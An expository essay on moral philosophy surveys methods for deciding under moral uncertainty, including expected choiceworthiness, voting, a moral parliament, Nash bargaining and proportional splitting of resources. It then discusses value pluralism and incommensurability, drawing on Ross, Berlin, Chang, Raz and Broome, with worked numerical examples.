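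The other example starts from Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries are obliged to give away much of their income, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Many people reject the argument but can't be certain that it fails. MacAskill and colleagues try to estimate what is at stake for them. The charity evaluator GiveWell calculated in 2016 that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a young child's life. On common-sense morality, it would be wrong to let a child drown to save $3,200, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would still be wrong if the money only removed a one in ten chance of the child drowning. So the reasons to give if Singer is right are at least ten times as strong as the reasons to keep the money if he is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in his view would therefore be enough to make giving the better choice.

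Their intuition is much less firm if the money gives the child only one extra chance in a hundred. So perhaps the ratio is below a hundred, and someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's view may spend the money on herself. The answer remains open for anyone whose credence is between 1 and 10 per cent.

MacAskill warned in 2019 that philosophers had been drawing practical conclusions like these too simply. Lockhart, for instance, had concluded that in the vast majority of cases the reasonable choice is not to have an abortion. MacAskill urges caution because people can reasonably compare the stakes of different theories in more than one way, and because doubts about one moral issue interact with doubts about others.

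The examples of meat and money interact in this way. Over forty years, $3,200 comes to about $1.53 a week. If a strict vegetarian diet costs even that much more than eating whatever is cheapest, a person has to weigh the animals she might spare against the child she might save with the money. Population ethics also matters here. On some theories, adding happy lives makes the world better, so someone who gives these theories credence may have a reason to buy meat from animals that lived well and would not otherwise have existed. The 5 per cent threshold for Jane's dinner doesn't account for any of this. MacAskill still thinks moral uncertainty matters in practice, and that it affects many more questions than people had noticed, including how far we may favour our own families.

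### Demands and permissions

Brian Weatherson distrusts philosophers who, like Pascal, expect us to act as if they were right once we admit they might be. Because Singer's argument might be right, MEC can seem to demand enormous sacrifices even from people who don't accept it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a moral view's implausible demands are already a reason to give it less credence, so holding them against MEC as well would count them twice. They add that nobody can derive a duty to give from moral doubt without estimating credences and stakes, as they did with the $3,200.

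This answers someone who rejects MEC merely because she thinks Singer is wrong, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that a 10 per cent credence in his view could take over her life. At that credence, she should keep giving until the loss from the next donation, if he is wrong, exceeds a ninth of what is at stake if he is right. For a well-paid person, that could take a long time. A defender of MEC can compare this to driving, where a 10 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian is far more than enough reason to stop. It is much less clear whether a 10 per cent chance of having wrongly failed to help someone should constrain a person just as firmly.

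MEC also has difficulty with permissions. Many moral theories allow people to do less than the best, and acts that are good but go beyond duty are called supererogatory. MEC has no obvious place for these acts because it selects the option with the highest score. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this depends on what makes an act supererogatory. MEC can accommodate such acts if they are only more praiseworthy than equally choiceworthy alternatives, or if the options tie overall but other people's interests support one more strongly.

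The difficulty remains on accounts that permit someone to choose an act even when she has somewhat more reason to choose another. MacAskill and colleagues find these accounts implausible and recommend that anyone who accepts one score the better act higher. But even if she were certain that both acts are permissible, MEC would select only one of them. They admit that this seems problematic and suggest that she may need a separate theory of what is permissible under moral uncertainty.

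Barry and Tomlin address only what a person may do under moral uncertainty, not what would be best. In their example, Sue can send her son to an excellent private school, or send him to an adequate state school and donate the money saved on fees to charities that fight global poverty. They think she should evaluate whole sets of options that she might treat as permissible, instead of scoring each option separately.

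In one version of this idea, Sue can make two kinds of mistake. She can allow herself something wrong or deny herself a freedom she has. Suppose that allowing herself the private school is a mistake of size 10 if it is wrong, and ruling it out is a mistake of size 2 if it is permissible. If her credence that it is wrong is 30 per cent, the expected size of the mistake is 3 for allowing it and 1.4 for ruling it out, so she should rule it out. If her credence is 10 per cent, the expected sizes are 1 and 1.8, so she may choose either school.

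This gives freedom some weight against moral risk, which MEC does not do directly. MacAskill and colleagues object that the approach requires moral theories to evaluate sets of options and to treat their own demandingness as morally bad. Barry and Tomlin allow for several versions of their approach and acknowledge that it makes comparisons between theories even harder. Sue, for example, would need to know how bad it is to give up a freedom compared with failing to help people in poverty.

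### Deontologists and expected value

Some deontologists would refuse to supply the numbers that MEC requires. An absolutist holds that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences, and no finite negative score seems to express that. But if the score is minus infinity, even a tiny probability of such an act rules an option out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would rule out driving a friend to the airport, because the driver might hit a pedestrian.

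One solution is to limit the value of good consequences. In the Stanford entry's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1000. Saving lives can then never justify an act certain to kill an innocent person, but a 1 per cent risk of killing one has an expected value of only −10 and may be worth taking. On these numbers, saving lives can't justify a risk above 10 per cent.

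In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney argues that deontologists who adopt finite values and expectations give up most of what was distinctive about their view. He proposes *stochastic dominance* instead. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so it dominates. This comparison uses only the order of the results, not the size of the gaps between them, so an absolutist can accept it.

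In Tarsney's example, a man has tickets to a big game but remembers telling his friend Petunia that he would help paint her house that day. He sent the message from hospital, under the influence of a strong painkiller, and is unsure whether such a promise binds him. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that it does and that it doesn't. The table gives the probability that each choice will turn out at least as well as each result, from worst to best:

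| | Breaks a binding promise | Helps without being obliged | Sees the game, breaking no promise | Keeps a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, so he ought to paint. If he thought the promise had only a 30 per cent chance of being binding, the game would be more likely to reach the third level, by 0.7 to 0.3, and neither choice would dominate. Deontologists had already suggested that an act becomes wrong once the risk of violating a duty passes some threshold, but critics asked why the threshold should be, say, 28 per cent and not 27. Tarsney derives a threshold of one half rather than stipulating it.

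The argument depends on ranking a kept promise above every other result. If keeping the promise were no better than helping Petunia on any other day, painting would dominate only if the man were certain he was bound. Threshold rules also have trouble with combinations of risks. In a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold for an unacceptable risk of shooting an unaware skier is one half, and each skier has an independent 40 per cent chance of being unaware. The marksman may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so he apparently may not shoot both. Tarsney offers a solution but concedes it is intuitively imperfect.

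In his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney suggests more generally that the rules for comparing and combining moral theories should come from the content of the theories themselves. Someone torn between two absolutist theories might then use dominance, and someone torn between two forms of utilitarianism might use expected value. The trustees are divided between the two kinds of theory, with a credence of 0.75 in theories about welfare and 0.25 in one about duties of justice, so they would still need a rule for combining them.

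## Letting theories vote, bargain or share resources

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) leads the trustees to programme B only if a point on theory 1 represents about as much at stake as a point on theory 2 or 3. In politics and business, people often make joint decisions without first agreeing how to measure one person's values against another's. Several philosophers have borrowed their methods, suggesting that a morally uncertain person imagine her theories as voters, as parties in a parliament or as part-owners of her money, and give more influence to the theories in which she has more credence.

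### Voting by credence

The simplest method is My Favourite Option, under which the trustees fund programme C because they have 0.60 credence that it is the best. Unlike My Favourite Theory (MFT), this method doesn't require them to count theories. If they split theory 1 into two versions that both favour programme A, the versions still contribute 0.40 in total.

But the method ignores stakes. The trustees would still fund C if theory 1 scored it −1,000 instead of 0. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes this objection with the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs matters too but not that of clams, 10 per cent that all animals count, and 20 per cent in a theory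 that absolutely forbids pork. Under MFT, she should order the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she should order the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible, against 40 per cent for the pie and 30 per cent for the curry. Yet the curry is the only dish that is not a serious wrong under any of her theories.

William MacAskill proposed a rule that makes use of each theory's whole ranking, in a 2016 article that became a chapter of his book with Bykvist and Ord. It comes from a voting system called the Borda count. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he defines an option's score on a theory as the number of options that rank below it. The person then multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results:

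| | Theory 1 (0.40) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.25) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Programme B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Programme C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 |

C wins again, though B now comes second. The Borda count suits theories that only rank the options, but the trustees' theories also specify how much better one option is than another, and the count ignores this. Under theory 1, B gets one point for coming second, and it would get the same point if it were barely better than C.

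The Borda count also depends on how the trustees divide up their options. Suppose the health campaign in programme A could use radio, posters or leaflets, and every theory ranks radio just above posters and posters just above leaflets. There are now five options. The radio campaign beats four of them on theory 1 and two on each of the other theories, for a total of 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 2 = 2.8. C beats four on theories 2 and 3, which gives it 0.60 × 4 = 2.4, and B gets 2.2. The trustees therefore fund the radio campaign, although every theory still ranks the campaign and C in the same order as before. To prevent this, they would have to decide when two options are versions of the same option, much as a defender of MFT has to decide when two theories are versions of the same theory.

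Another objection is that the count treats every step in a ranking as equally large, although a ranking gives only an order. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, instead proposes a rule that compares options in pairs. In pairwise comparisons, C beats both A and B by 0.60 to 0.40, however many versions of the campaign there are.

However, pairwise methods have trouble with cycles. In the earlier value pump example, each option loses to another by two to one. With all three options available, the Borda count declares a tie. But if the person considers them two at a time, the Borda count favours the one that ranks higher on theories with more combined credence, so she would pay to go round the same cycle.

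### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, suggested that moral theories could bargain as well as vote, as legislators do. A person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom, who developed the idea with Toby Ord, presented it as a metaphor that is roughly right. In his example, someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might give part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

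In the trustees' parliament, theory 1 has 40 delegates, theory 2 has 35 and theory 3 has 25. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the 60 delegates for theories 2 and 3 could pass programme C without talking to the other 40. Bostrom avoids this by supposing that the delegates wrongly believe an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person doesn't have to leave her conduct to chance.

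Newberry and Ord adopt this arrangement, which they call proportional chances voting, and explain why it encourages compromise. Without a deal, the trustees' delegates expect a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. They can compare this with voting unanimously for B:

| | Expected value of the lottery | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 = 4 | 8 |
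| Theory 2 | 0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 10 = 6 | 7 |
| Theory 3 | 0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 10 = 6.8 | 7 |

Every delegate prefers B. Multiplying all of theory 1's scores by ten would change 4 and 8 to 40 and 80, and its delegates would still prefer B. So the parliament can choose the same programme as MEC without assuming that the theories share a scale.

The delegates may not reach this agreement. If those for theories 1 and 2 vote for B, the 25 for theory 3 do better by continuing to vote for C, since they then expect 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.75 instead of 7. The delegates for theory 2 have the same incentive. B still gets the most votes if only one of these groups votes for C, but if both do, C wins by 60 votes to 40. The deal also depends on the delegates misunderstanding the procedure. If those for theories 2 and 3 knew that the most popular option always wins, they would have no reason to compromise.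 Newberry and Ord reply that we can stipulate whatever we like about imaginary delegates. That makes the procedure coherent, but it is less clear why a person should act on a deal that her delegates would have refused if they had understood the rules.

Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament finds compromises that MEC can't. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories. Option X scores 10 on the first and 1 on the second, option Y scores 1 and 10, and option Z scores 5 on both. Many people would choose Z, since X and Y are each barely acceptable on one of the theories. MEC never selects Z, because either X or Y has a higher weighted sum at any exchange rate between the theories. But proportional chances voting doesn't obviously select Z either. Delegates who expect a fair lottery between X and Y have an expected score of 5.5, so they would reject a certain 5 unless they disliked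 risk.

Newberry and Ord think Kira's delegates would probably settle on the lentil curry. The delegates who care about clams would bargain against the linguine, everyone except those who care only about humans would bargain against the pie, and nobody would strongly object to the curry. This prediction rests on judgement rather than calculation. Newberry and Ord concede that political theorists have never agreed on the ideal parliament, so specifying one for moral theories may be as hard as designing an ideal government.

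### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the informal talks with a formula from economics. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts which agreement rational people will reach, given what each of them would get if the talks broke down. In the version for moral theories, a person chooses the option x with the highest value of

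N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u₁(x) is the choiceworthiness of x on theory 1, and p₁ is her credence in that theory. The *disagreement point* is whatever happens if there is no agreement, and d₁ is its choiceworthiness on theory 1. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. Lotteries over options also count as options.

Suppose the disagreement point combines the worst result on each theory, which for the trustees means scores of 0, 0 and 2. Programme B then gets 8^0.40 × 7^0.35 × 5^0.25, or about 6.8. A and C get 0, because each is the worst option on at least one theory, which makes one of its factors 0. No lottery does better than B. B still wins if the trustees multiply theory 1's scores by ten, because every product grows by the same factor. Splitting theory 1 into two identical versions doesn't change the result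 either, because their exponents of 0.20 add up to 0.40.

The choice of disagreement point matters a great deal, however. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, since nobody is really bargaining. Besides the worst results, they suggest a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. Another suggestion is an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. The trustees get different answers from these:

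| Disagreement point | Scores on theories 1, 2 and 3 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The worst result on each theory | 0, 0, 2 | B |
| A lottery by credence | 4, 6, 6.8 | About a 77% chance of B and a 23% chance of C |
| Programme A, as the best publicity | 10, 0, 2 | A |
| Programme C, as the usual policy | 0, 10, 10 | C |

In the second row, B improves on the lottery by only 0.2 on theory 3, so the formula adds some chance of C. In the last two rows the default always wins, because some theory already ranks it first and any change would be worse on that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever point gives the most satisfactory results, but the trustees would then need a view on which results are satisfactory.

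Even an application that nobody would fund can shift the disagreement point. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah runs a grant-making programme and isn't sure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans. He receives four applications:

| | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
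| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credence is evenly divided, so the products need no weighting. Without the rat research, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease gets 5 × 9 = 45, and the cash and the leaflets get 0. With the rat research, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Eradicating the disease then gets 65 × 9 = 585, but the cash gets 60 × 10 = 600 and wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that he should take the worst scores only from options on the *Pareto frontier*, which are those where no other option scores higher on one theory without scoring lower on the other. Versions of MEC that rescale theories by how widely their scores vary have the same problem and can use the same solution.

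Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, describe a further difficulty. If a person gives any credence to a theory on which every outcome is equally good, that theory makes every product zero, and the formula gives almost no guidance. She can leave the theory out of the calculation, but she needs a reason for ignoring it that doesn't also apply to her other unlikely theories.

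Another weakness of the formula is that it is insensitive to stakes when there are only two options. Greaves imagines someone with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. If the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by credence, she should eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, even if the possible wrong is made a hundred times as serious. With more options, stakes can affect the result, but the formula compares only the stakes of different issues within a single theory, not stakes across theories.

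### Dividing the money

Unlike the trustees, who can fund only one programme, many donors can divide their money. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. Under one, she should give her fortune to an initiative that supplies deworming pills to distant children. Under the other, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, a policy they call Proportionality.

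MEC generally recommends giving everything to one charity instead. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming is worth 5 and a dollar spent on soup kitchens is worth 1, and 40 per cent in a theory that reverses these values. The expected value of a dollar is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens. Deworming is the better use of every dollar, so she should give it everything. She has a reason to diversify only if the value of further donations falls as a charity receives more.

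Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that many people feel drawn to splitting in cases like this. Their formula can recommend it even when each extra dollar does as much good as the last. But it then ranks splitting equally with using a weighted coin to decide where Jane sends the whole sum, and they doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. The formula can also rank such a lottery above both of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Greaves adds that people also want to hedge when they are unsure only about the facts, and Nash bargaining between theories doesn't recommend hedging there. I think this weakens the case for Proportionality considerably, because the preference for splitting may have little to do with moral uncertainty.

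Proportionality also has two problems that Kaczmarek and colleagues themselves point out. It offers no guidance about choices that a person can't divide, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. And it can be self-defeating. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Yet both theories count anti-malaria bed nets as a good use of the money, just not the best one. If f, c and m are the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are:

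- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while giving all of it to the malaria charity is worth 3 on both.

To solve both problems, Kaczmarek and colleagues turn Proportionality into a starting point for bargaining. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares on their own or make contracts with each other, and the Nash formula determines which contract they make. The disagreement point is the proportional split, which has a clearer rationale than most alternatives. Jane's representatives would agree to spend everything on bed nets. In the case of the deworming pills and the soup kitchens, they have nothing to gain from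 a contract, so Jane splits her fortune.

When the choice can't be divided, each representative receives a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. The trustees' representatives start from the lottery over A and C and agree on a contract that gives B about a 72 per cent chance and C about 28 per cent. In one version of the theory the trustees then draw lots, and in another they choose the programme most likely to win, which is B. If someone has 10 per cent credence that she ought to push the man, the second version rules out pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether she should let a lottery decide instead, and they don't choose between the versions.

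The trustees' figures differ from those in the Nash table because Kaczmarek and colleagues use a simpler formula without the exponents. They call the difference unimportant for their purposes, but without the exponents the result again depends on how theories are counted. If the trustees divide theory 1 into two identical versions, each with its own representative, the chance of C falls from 28 to 17 per cent, although the starting lottery is the same.

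Dividing resources limits how much a demanding theory can require. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, George could buy his dream car or save a child's life. He mostly believes in common-sense morality, which permits either, but gives some credence to Peter Singer's view that he must donate. If that credence is 10 per cent, the representative of Singer's view donates 10 per cent of George's spare money, and the representative of common-sense morality may spend the rest on a car or donate it. Under MEC, there would be no such limit on what George must donate. But dividing resources also keeps his required donation at a tenth, however many lives the rest could save.

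Some philanthropists already divide their budgets in roughly this way. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, described a policy of *worldview diversification*. Kaczmarek and colleagues summarise this as dividing its credence among several "worldviews" and allocating some resources to each, though they find the rationale somewhat imprecise. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had already argued that bargaining between moral theories could justify something like this policy. That justification is incomplete because the worldviews combine moral views with factual ones. If two worldviews differ only about which intervention works, bargaining between moral theories gives a grant-maker no reason to fund both, though diminishing returns might.

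### Bargains over several choices

A deal often requires one party to give way on a minor issue in return for getting its way on a major one, so a person who considers one issue at a time may miss it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this can cost. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing does. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second is the common-sense one:

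| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the choices separately, each has only two options, and under the Nash formula she should toss a fair coin both times. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, the formula selects letting two die and reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. So a rule meant to give every theory fair influence can, when applied one choice at a time, lead to a plan that is far worse on both theories than another available plan.

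Newberry and Ord find the same weakness in their parliament. The delegates can avoid such results by considering more choices together, and the problem disappears if they decide all the choices in a person's life at once. But nobody could then work out what they would decide. MEC avoids this dilemma because adding up scores on a shared scale gives the same answer for separate issues whether they are considered singly or together. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of MEC. Their 2024 article leaves the question open.

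Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should, and she gets the better result. This rule is sensible for choices that arise at the same time, but less helpful if she learns about the donation a year after the killing. It may also give two people with the same credences and choices different recommendations because one can plan further ahead.

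Harry Lloyd's property rights theory makes moral theories part-owners of a person's resources and lets them trade influence over present choices for influence over later ones. Suppose utilitarianism's representative gives way over a killing in return for a larger share of Jenny's donation next year. If Jenny loses confidence in utilitarianism before then, much of the promised donation can go to homeless people instead. Lloyd thinks her old credences shouldn't bind her, so he works out each decision as if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

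## Value pluralism: several basic values at once

Weighing, voting and bargaining are methods for people who don't know which moral theory is true, but a value pluralist can be certain about everything that matters morally and still have no single good to maximise.

### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross set out the best-known theory of this sort in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes it as a rival to both Kantianism and utilitarianism, and singles out the idea of a *prima facie* duty as its most innovative element. Ross listed seven such duties, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) explains along these lines:

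- fidelity: keeping promises
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude: repaying people who have helped us
- justice: matching happiness to merit
- beneficence: doing good to others
- self-improvement: becoming a better person
- non-maleficence: not harming anyone

A prima facie duty always has some weight, even on closer inspection, although the Latin phrase means "at first glance". Another duty may outweigh it, and none of the seven always comes first. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and finds an injured cyclist on the way. He ought to stay and help, because beneficence outweighs fidelity here. The promise still has some weight, so he should ring his friend and apologise.

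A trustee who accepts Ross's list doesn't have to divide her belief among theories. Reparation supports programme C, because the company whose money she is spending drove the villagers off their land. Beneficence supports programme A, which would reach millions. She can be sure that both duties are real, but she has no formula for weighing them in this choice.

### Conflict and loss

Isaiah Berlin made conflict between values a central theme of his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". As Ruth Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, he held that we can't fully realise all the fundamental values together, because achieving one can mean losing another. For example, someone who discovers that her spouse has been unfaithful gains knowledge but loses happiness, and a judge may have to choose between justice and mercy.

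A monist can accept that choosing one good sometimes means giving up another. A hedonist thinks pleasure is the only good, but if she has one free evening, she still can't go to both the concert and the party. Many pluralists add that a gain in one value can't always make up for a loss in another. In an example from Chang, a person is offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. She may be right to take it, but however exciting the work is, it won't replace the friendships.

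Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued for pluralism on the grounds that people can choose correctly and still have good reason to regret what they gave up. Someone who takes £20 instead of £10 has nothing to regret, since she has everything the smaller sum would have given her and more. If there were only one basic value, every correct moral choice would seem to be like this. Pluralists can easily explain the regret, because the rejected option was worse overall but offered something the chosen one did not.

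David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum used weakness of will to argue for pluralism. They held that it is puzzling for anyone to knowingly choose less of the one thing she values, but less puzzling if the worse option offers something else she values. Stocker, though a pluralist himself, rejects this argument because a hedonist may know that one option is more pleasant and still be drawn to the more unusual one.

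### How monists reply

Thomas Hurka answers the argument from regret with the example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. The second option is better, but the first person then gets nothing, and a hedonist can regret that. Similarly, if pleasure and knowledge are both sources of one deeper value, someone who rightly chooses knowledge has still lost some pleasure.

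The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism objects that this isn't a moral loss. If pleasure is all that matters, it makes no moral difference who gets it, so the hedonist may feel sorry for the first person but can't think that anything of moral value has been lost. Hurka could reply that people confuse the two kinds of regret. Introspection seems unlikely to settle which view is right.

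People also miss what they gave up when nobody would suspect a deep conflict of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. She may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla can't replace the chocolate. Regret alone is therefore weak evidence for pluralism, and even weaker evidence that nobody can rank the options.

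Monists also argue that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory with fewer basic principles. A list like Ross's seems to need a further explanation of why these items are on it. A monist can explain this by saying that each item contributes to well-being, or whatever the basic value is. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if it is false, and that we have no reason to expect the true one to have few.

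Monists and pluralists also disagree about John Stuart Mill's higher and lower pleasures. If no quantity of doughnuts could outweigh a life of learning, pleasure from doughnuts and pleasure from learning seem to be different kinds of value. A monist can answer that each doughnut adds less than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit of value, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2, so a life of learning worth 3 is always better. But James Griffin thought someone might prefer a certain amount of one good to any amount of another even if the second never lost its appeal.

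### Several good things, or several kinds of goodness

Monism conflicts only with foundational pluralism, so monists and pluralists can agree on more than these disputes suggest. Hurka's monist, for example, treats pleasure and knowledge as separate values in everyday choices but traces both to a deeper one, and so is also a non-foundational pluralist.

Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, draws a related distinction between weak and strong pluralism. He points out that pluralism must claim more than that many things are good, since even a pessimist thinks that more than one possible life is good. *Weak pluralism* is the view that there are several explanations of what makes things good. A hedonist would explain the goodness of every good thing in the same way, by saying that it is an episode of pleasure or contains one. G. E. Moore was a weak pluralist because he thought that beauty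 and certain relationships also make things good. *Strong pluralism* is the view that there are several kinds of goodness, none of which we can analyse in terms of the others.

Moore is therefore a weak pluralist but not a strong one. He recognised only one kind of goodness, although he thought the goodness of a whole need not equal the sum of the goodness of its parts. Someone with his view can still aim to maximise a single total. The same may be true of many of the philosophers who favoured an objective list in the PhilPapers Survey, since a list of several goods doesn't by itself imply several kinds of goodness. Strong pluralism is a more serious challenge to maximising one good.

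Many strong pluralists also believe that their values are incommensurable, and Stocker treats "plural values" and "incommensurable values" as nearly synonymous. But philosophers use "incommensurable" in several ways. In Chang's usage, two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. They may still be comparable, because we can often rank things without being able to say how much better one is. Williams similarly argued that a town council can weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without supposing that both are amounts of some third thing.

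So pluralism doesn't automatically make options incomparable. To show that some options really are, philosophers need a separate argument.

### Two careers and a small improvement

The usual argument appears in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose the law career comes in a slightly better version, with the same work and an extra £500 a year. Chang calls the reasoning the *small-improvement argument*:

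1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. The improved law career is better than the original one.
3. The improved law career is not better than the music career.
4. If the law and music careers were equally good, anything better than the law career would also be better than the music career.
5. So the two careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

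The fourth step depends on how equality works. If two piles of coins have the same value, adding a penny to one makes it more valuable than the other. Likewise, if both careers scored 80, the improved law career might score 81 and would beat music. Since the extra £500 doesn't seem to settle the choice, the original careers can't have had equal scores, and no other pair of scores fits the first step.

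The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The simplest objection is that one career really is better and the person can't tell which. Ignorance would also explain why £500 makes no difference to her, since she may think either career could be better by much more than that. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, doubt that ignorance accounts for cases like this, because more study and expert advice often don't seem to help. That is some evidence against the objection, but it doesn't refute it, because the missing knowledge could be very hard to acquire.

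### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz accepts that neither career is better, that they aren't equally good, and that there is nothing more to discover about their ranking. He calls this incommensurability and uses "incomparable" to mean the same thing.

Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on people's refusal to compare. Many would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, people who are capable of companionship don't rank it against money at all, so their indignation doesn't show that companionship is worth more. Chang objects that incomparability works in both directions, whereas people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay for one if they could. This suggests that they do rank friendship above money, at least up to a point.

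Chang argues that the careers may be comparable after all. The small-improvement argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", but this makes the careers incomparable only if two things can't compare in any other way. Chang proposes a fourth relation, *parity*. Two things are on a par if neither is better and they are too different to be equally good, but they belong in the same range of value.

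Chang's main example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly worse than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that a small difference of one kind can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This resembles a notorious argument about baldness. One hair never seems to make the difference between a man who is bald and a man who isn't, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

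In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome argues that the whole problem arises because "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. There are many acceptable ways to make it precise. Suppose there are a hundred, and law is better on 40 of them and music on the other 60. Then it is neither true nor false that law is better. An extra £500 would improve the law career and might raise the 40 to 42, but that wouldn't settle the comparison. On this account the first premise of the argument isn't true, because one of the careers is better on every way of making "better" precise.

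Broome originally relied on his "collapsing principle", which says roughly that if it is false that X is better than Y, but not false that Y is better than X, then Y is better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries and doesn't care about size otherwise. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely no better than France for Elson's purposes, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which would be true only if France were definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which would be true only if France were definitely not large.

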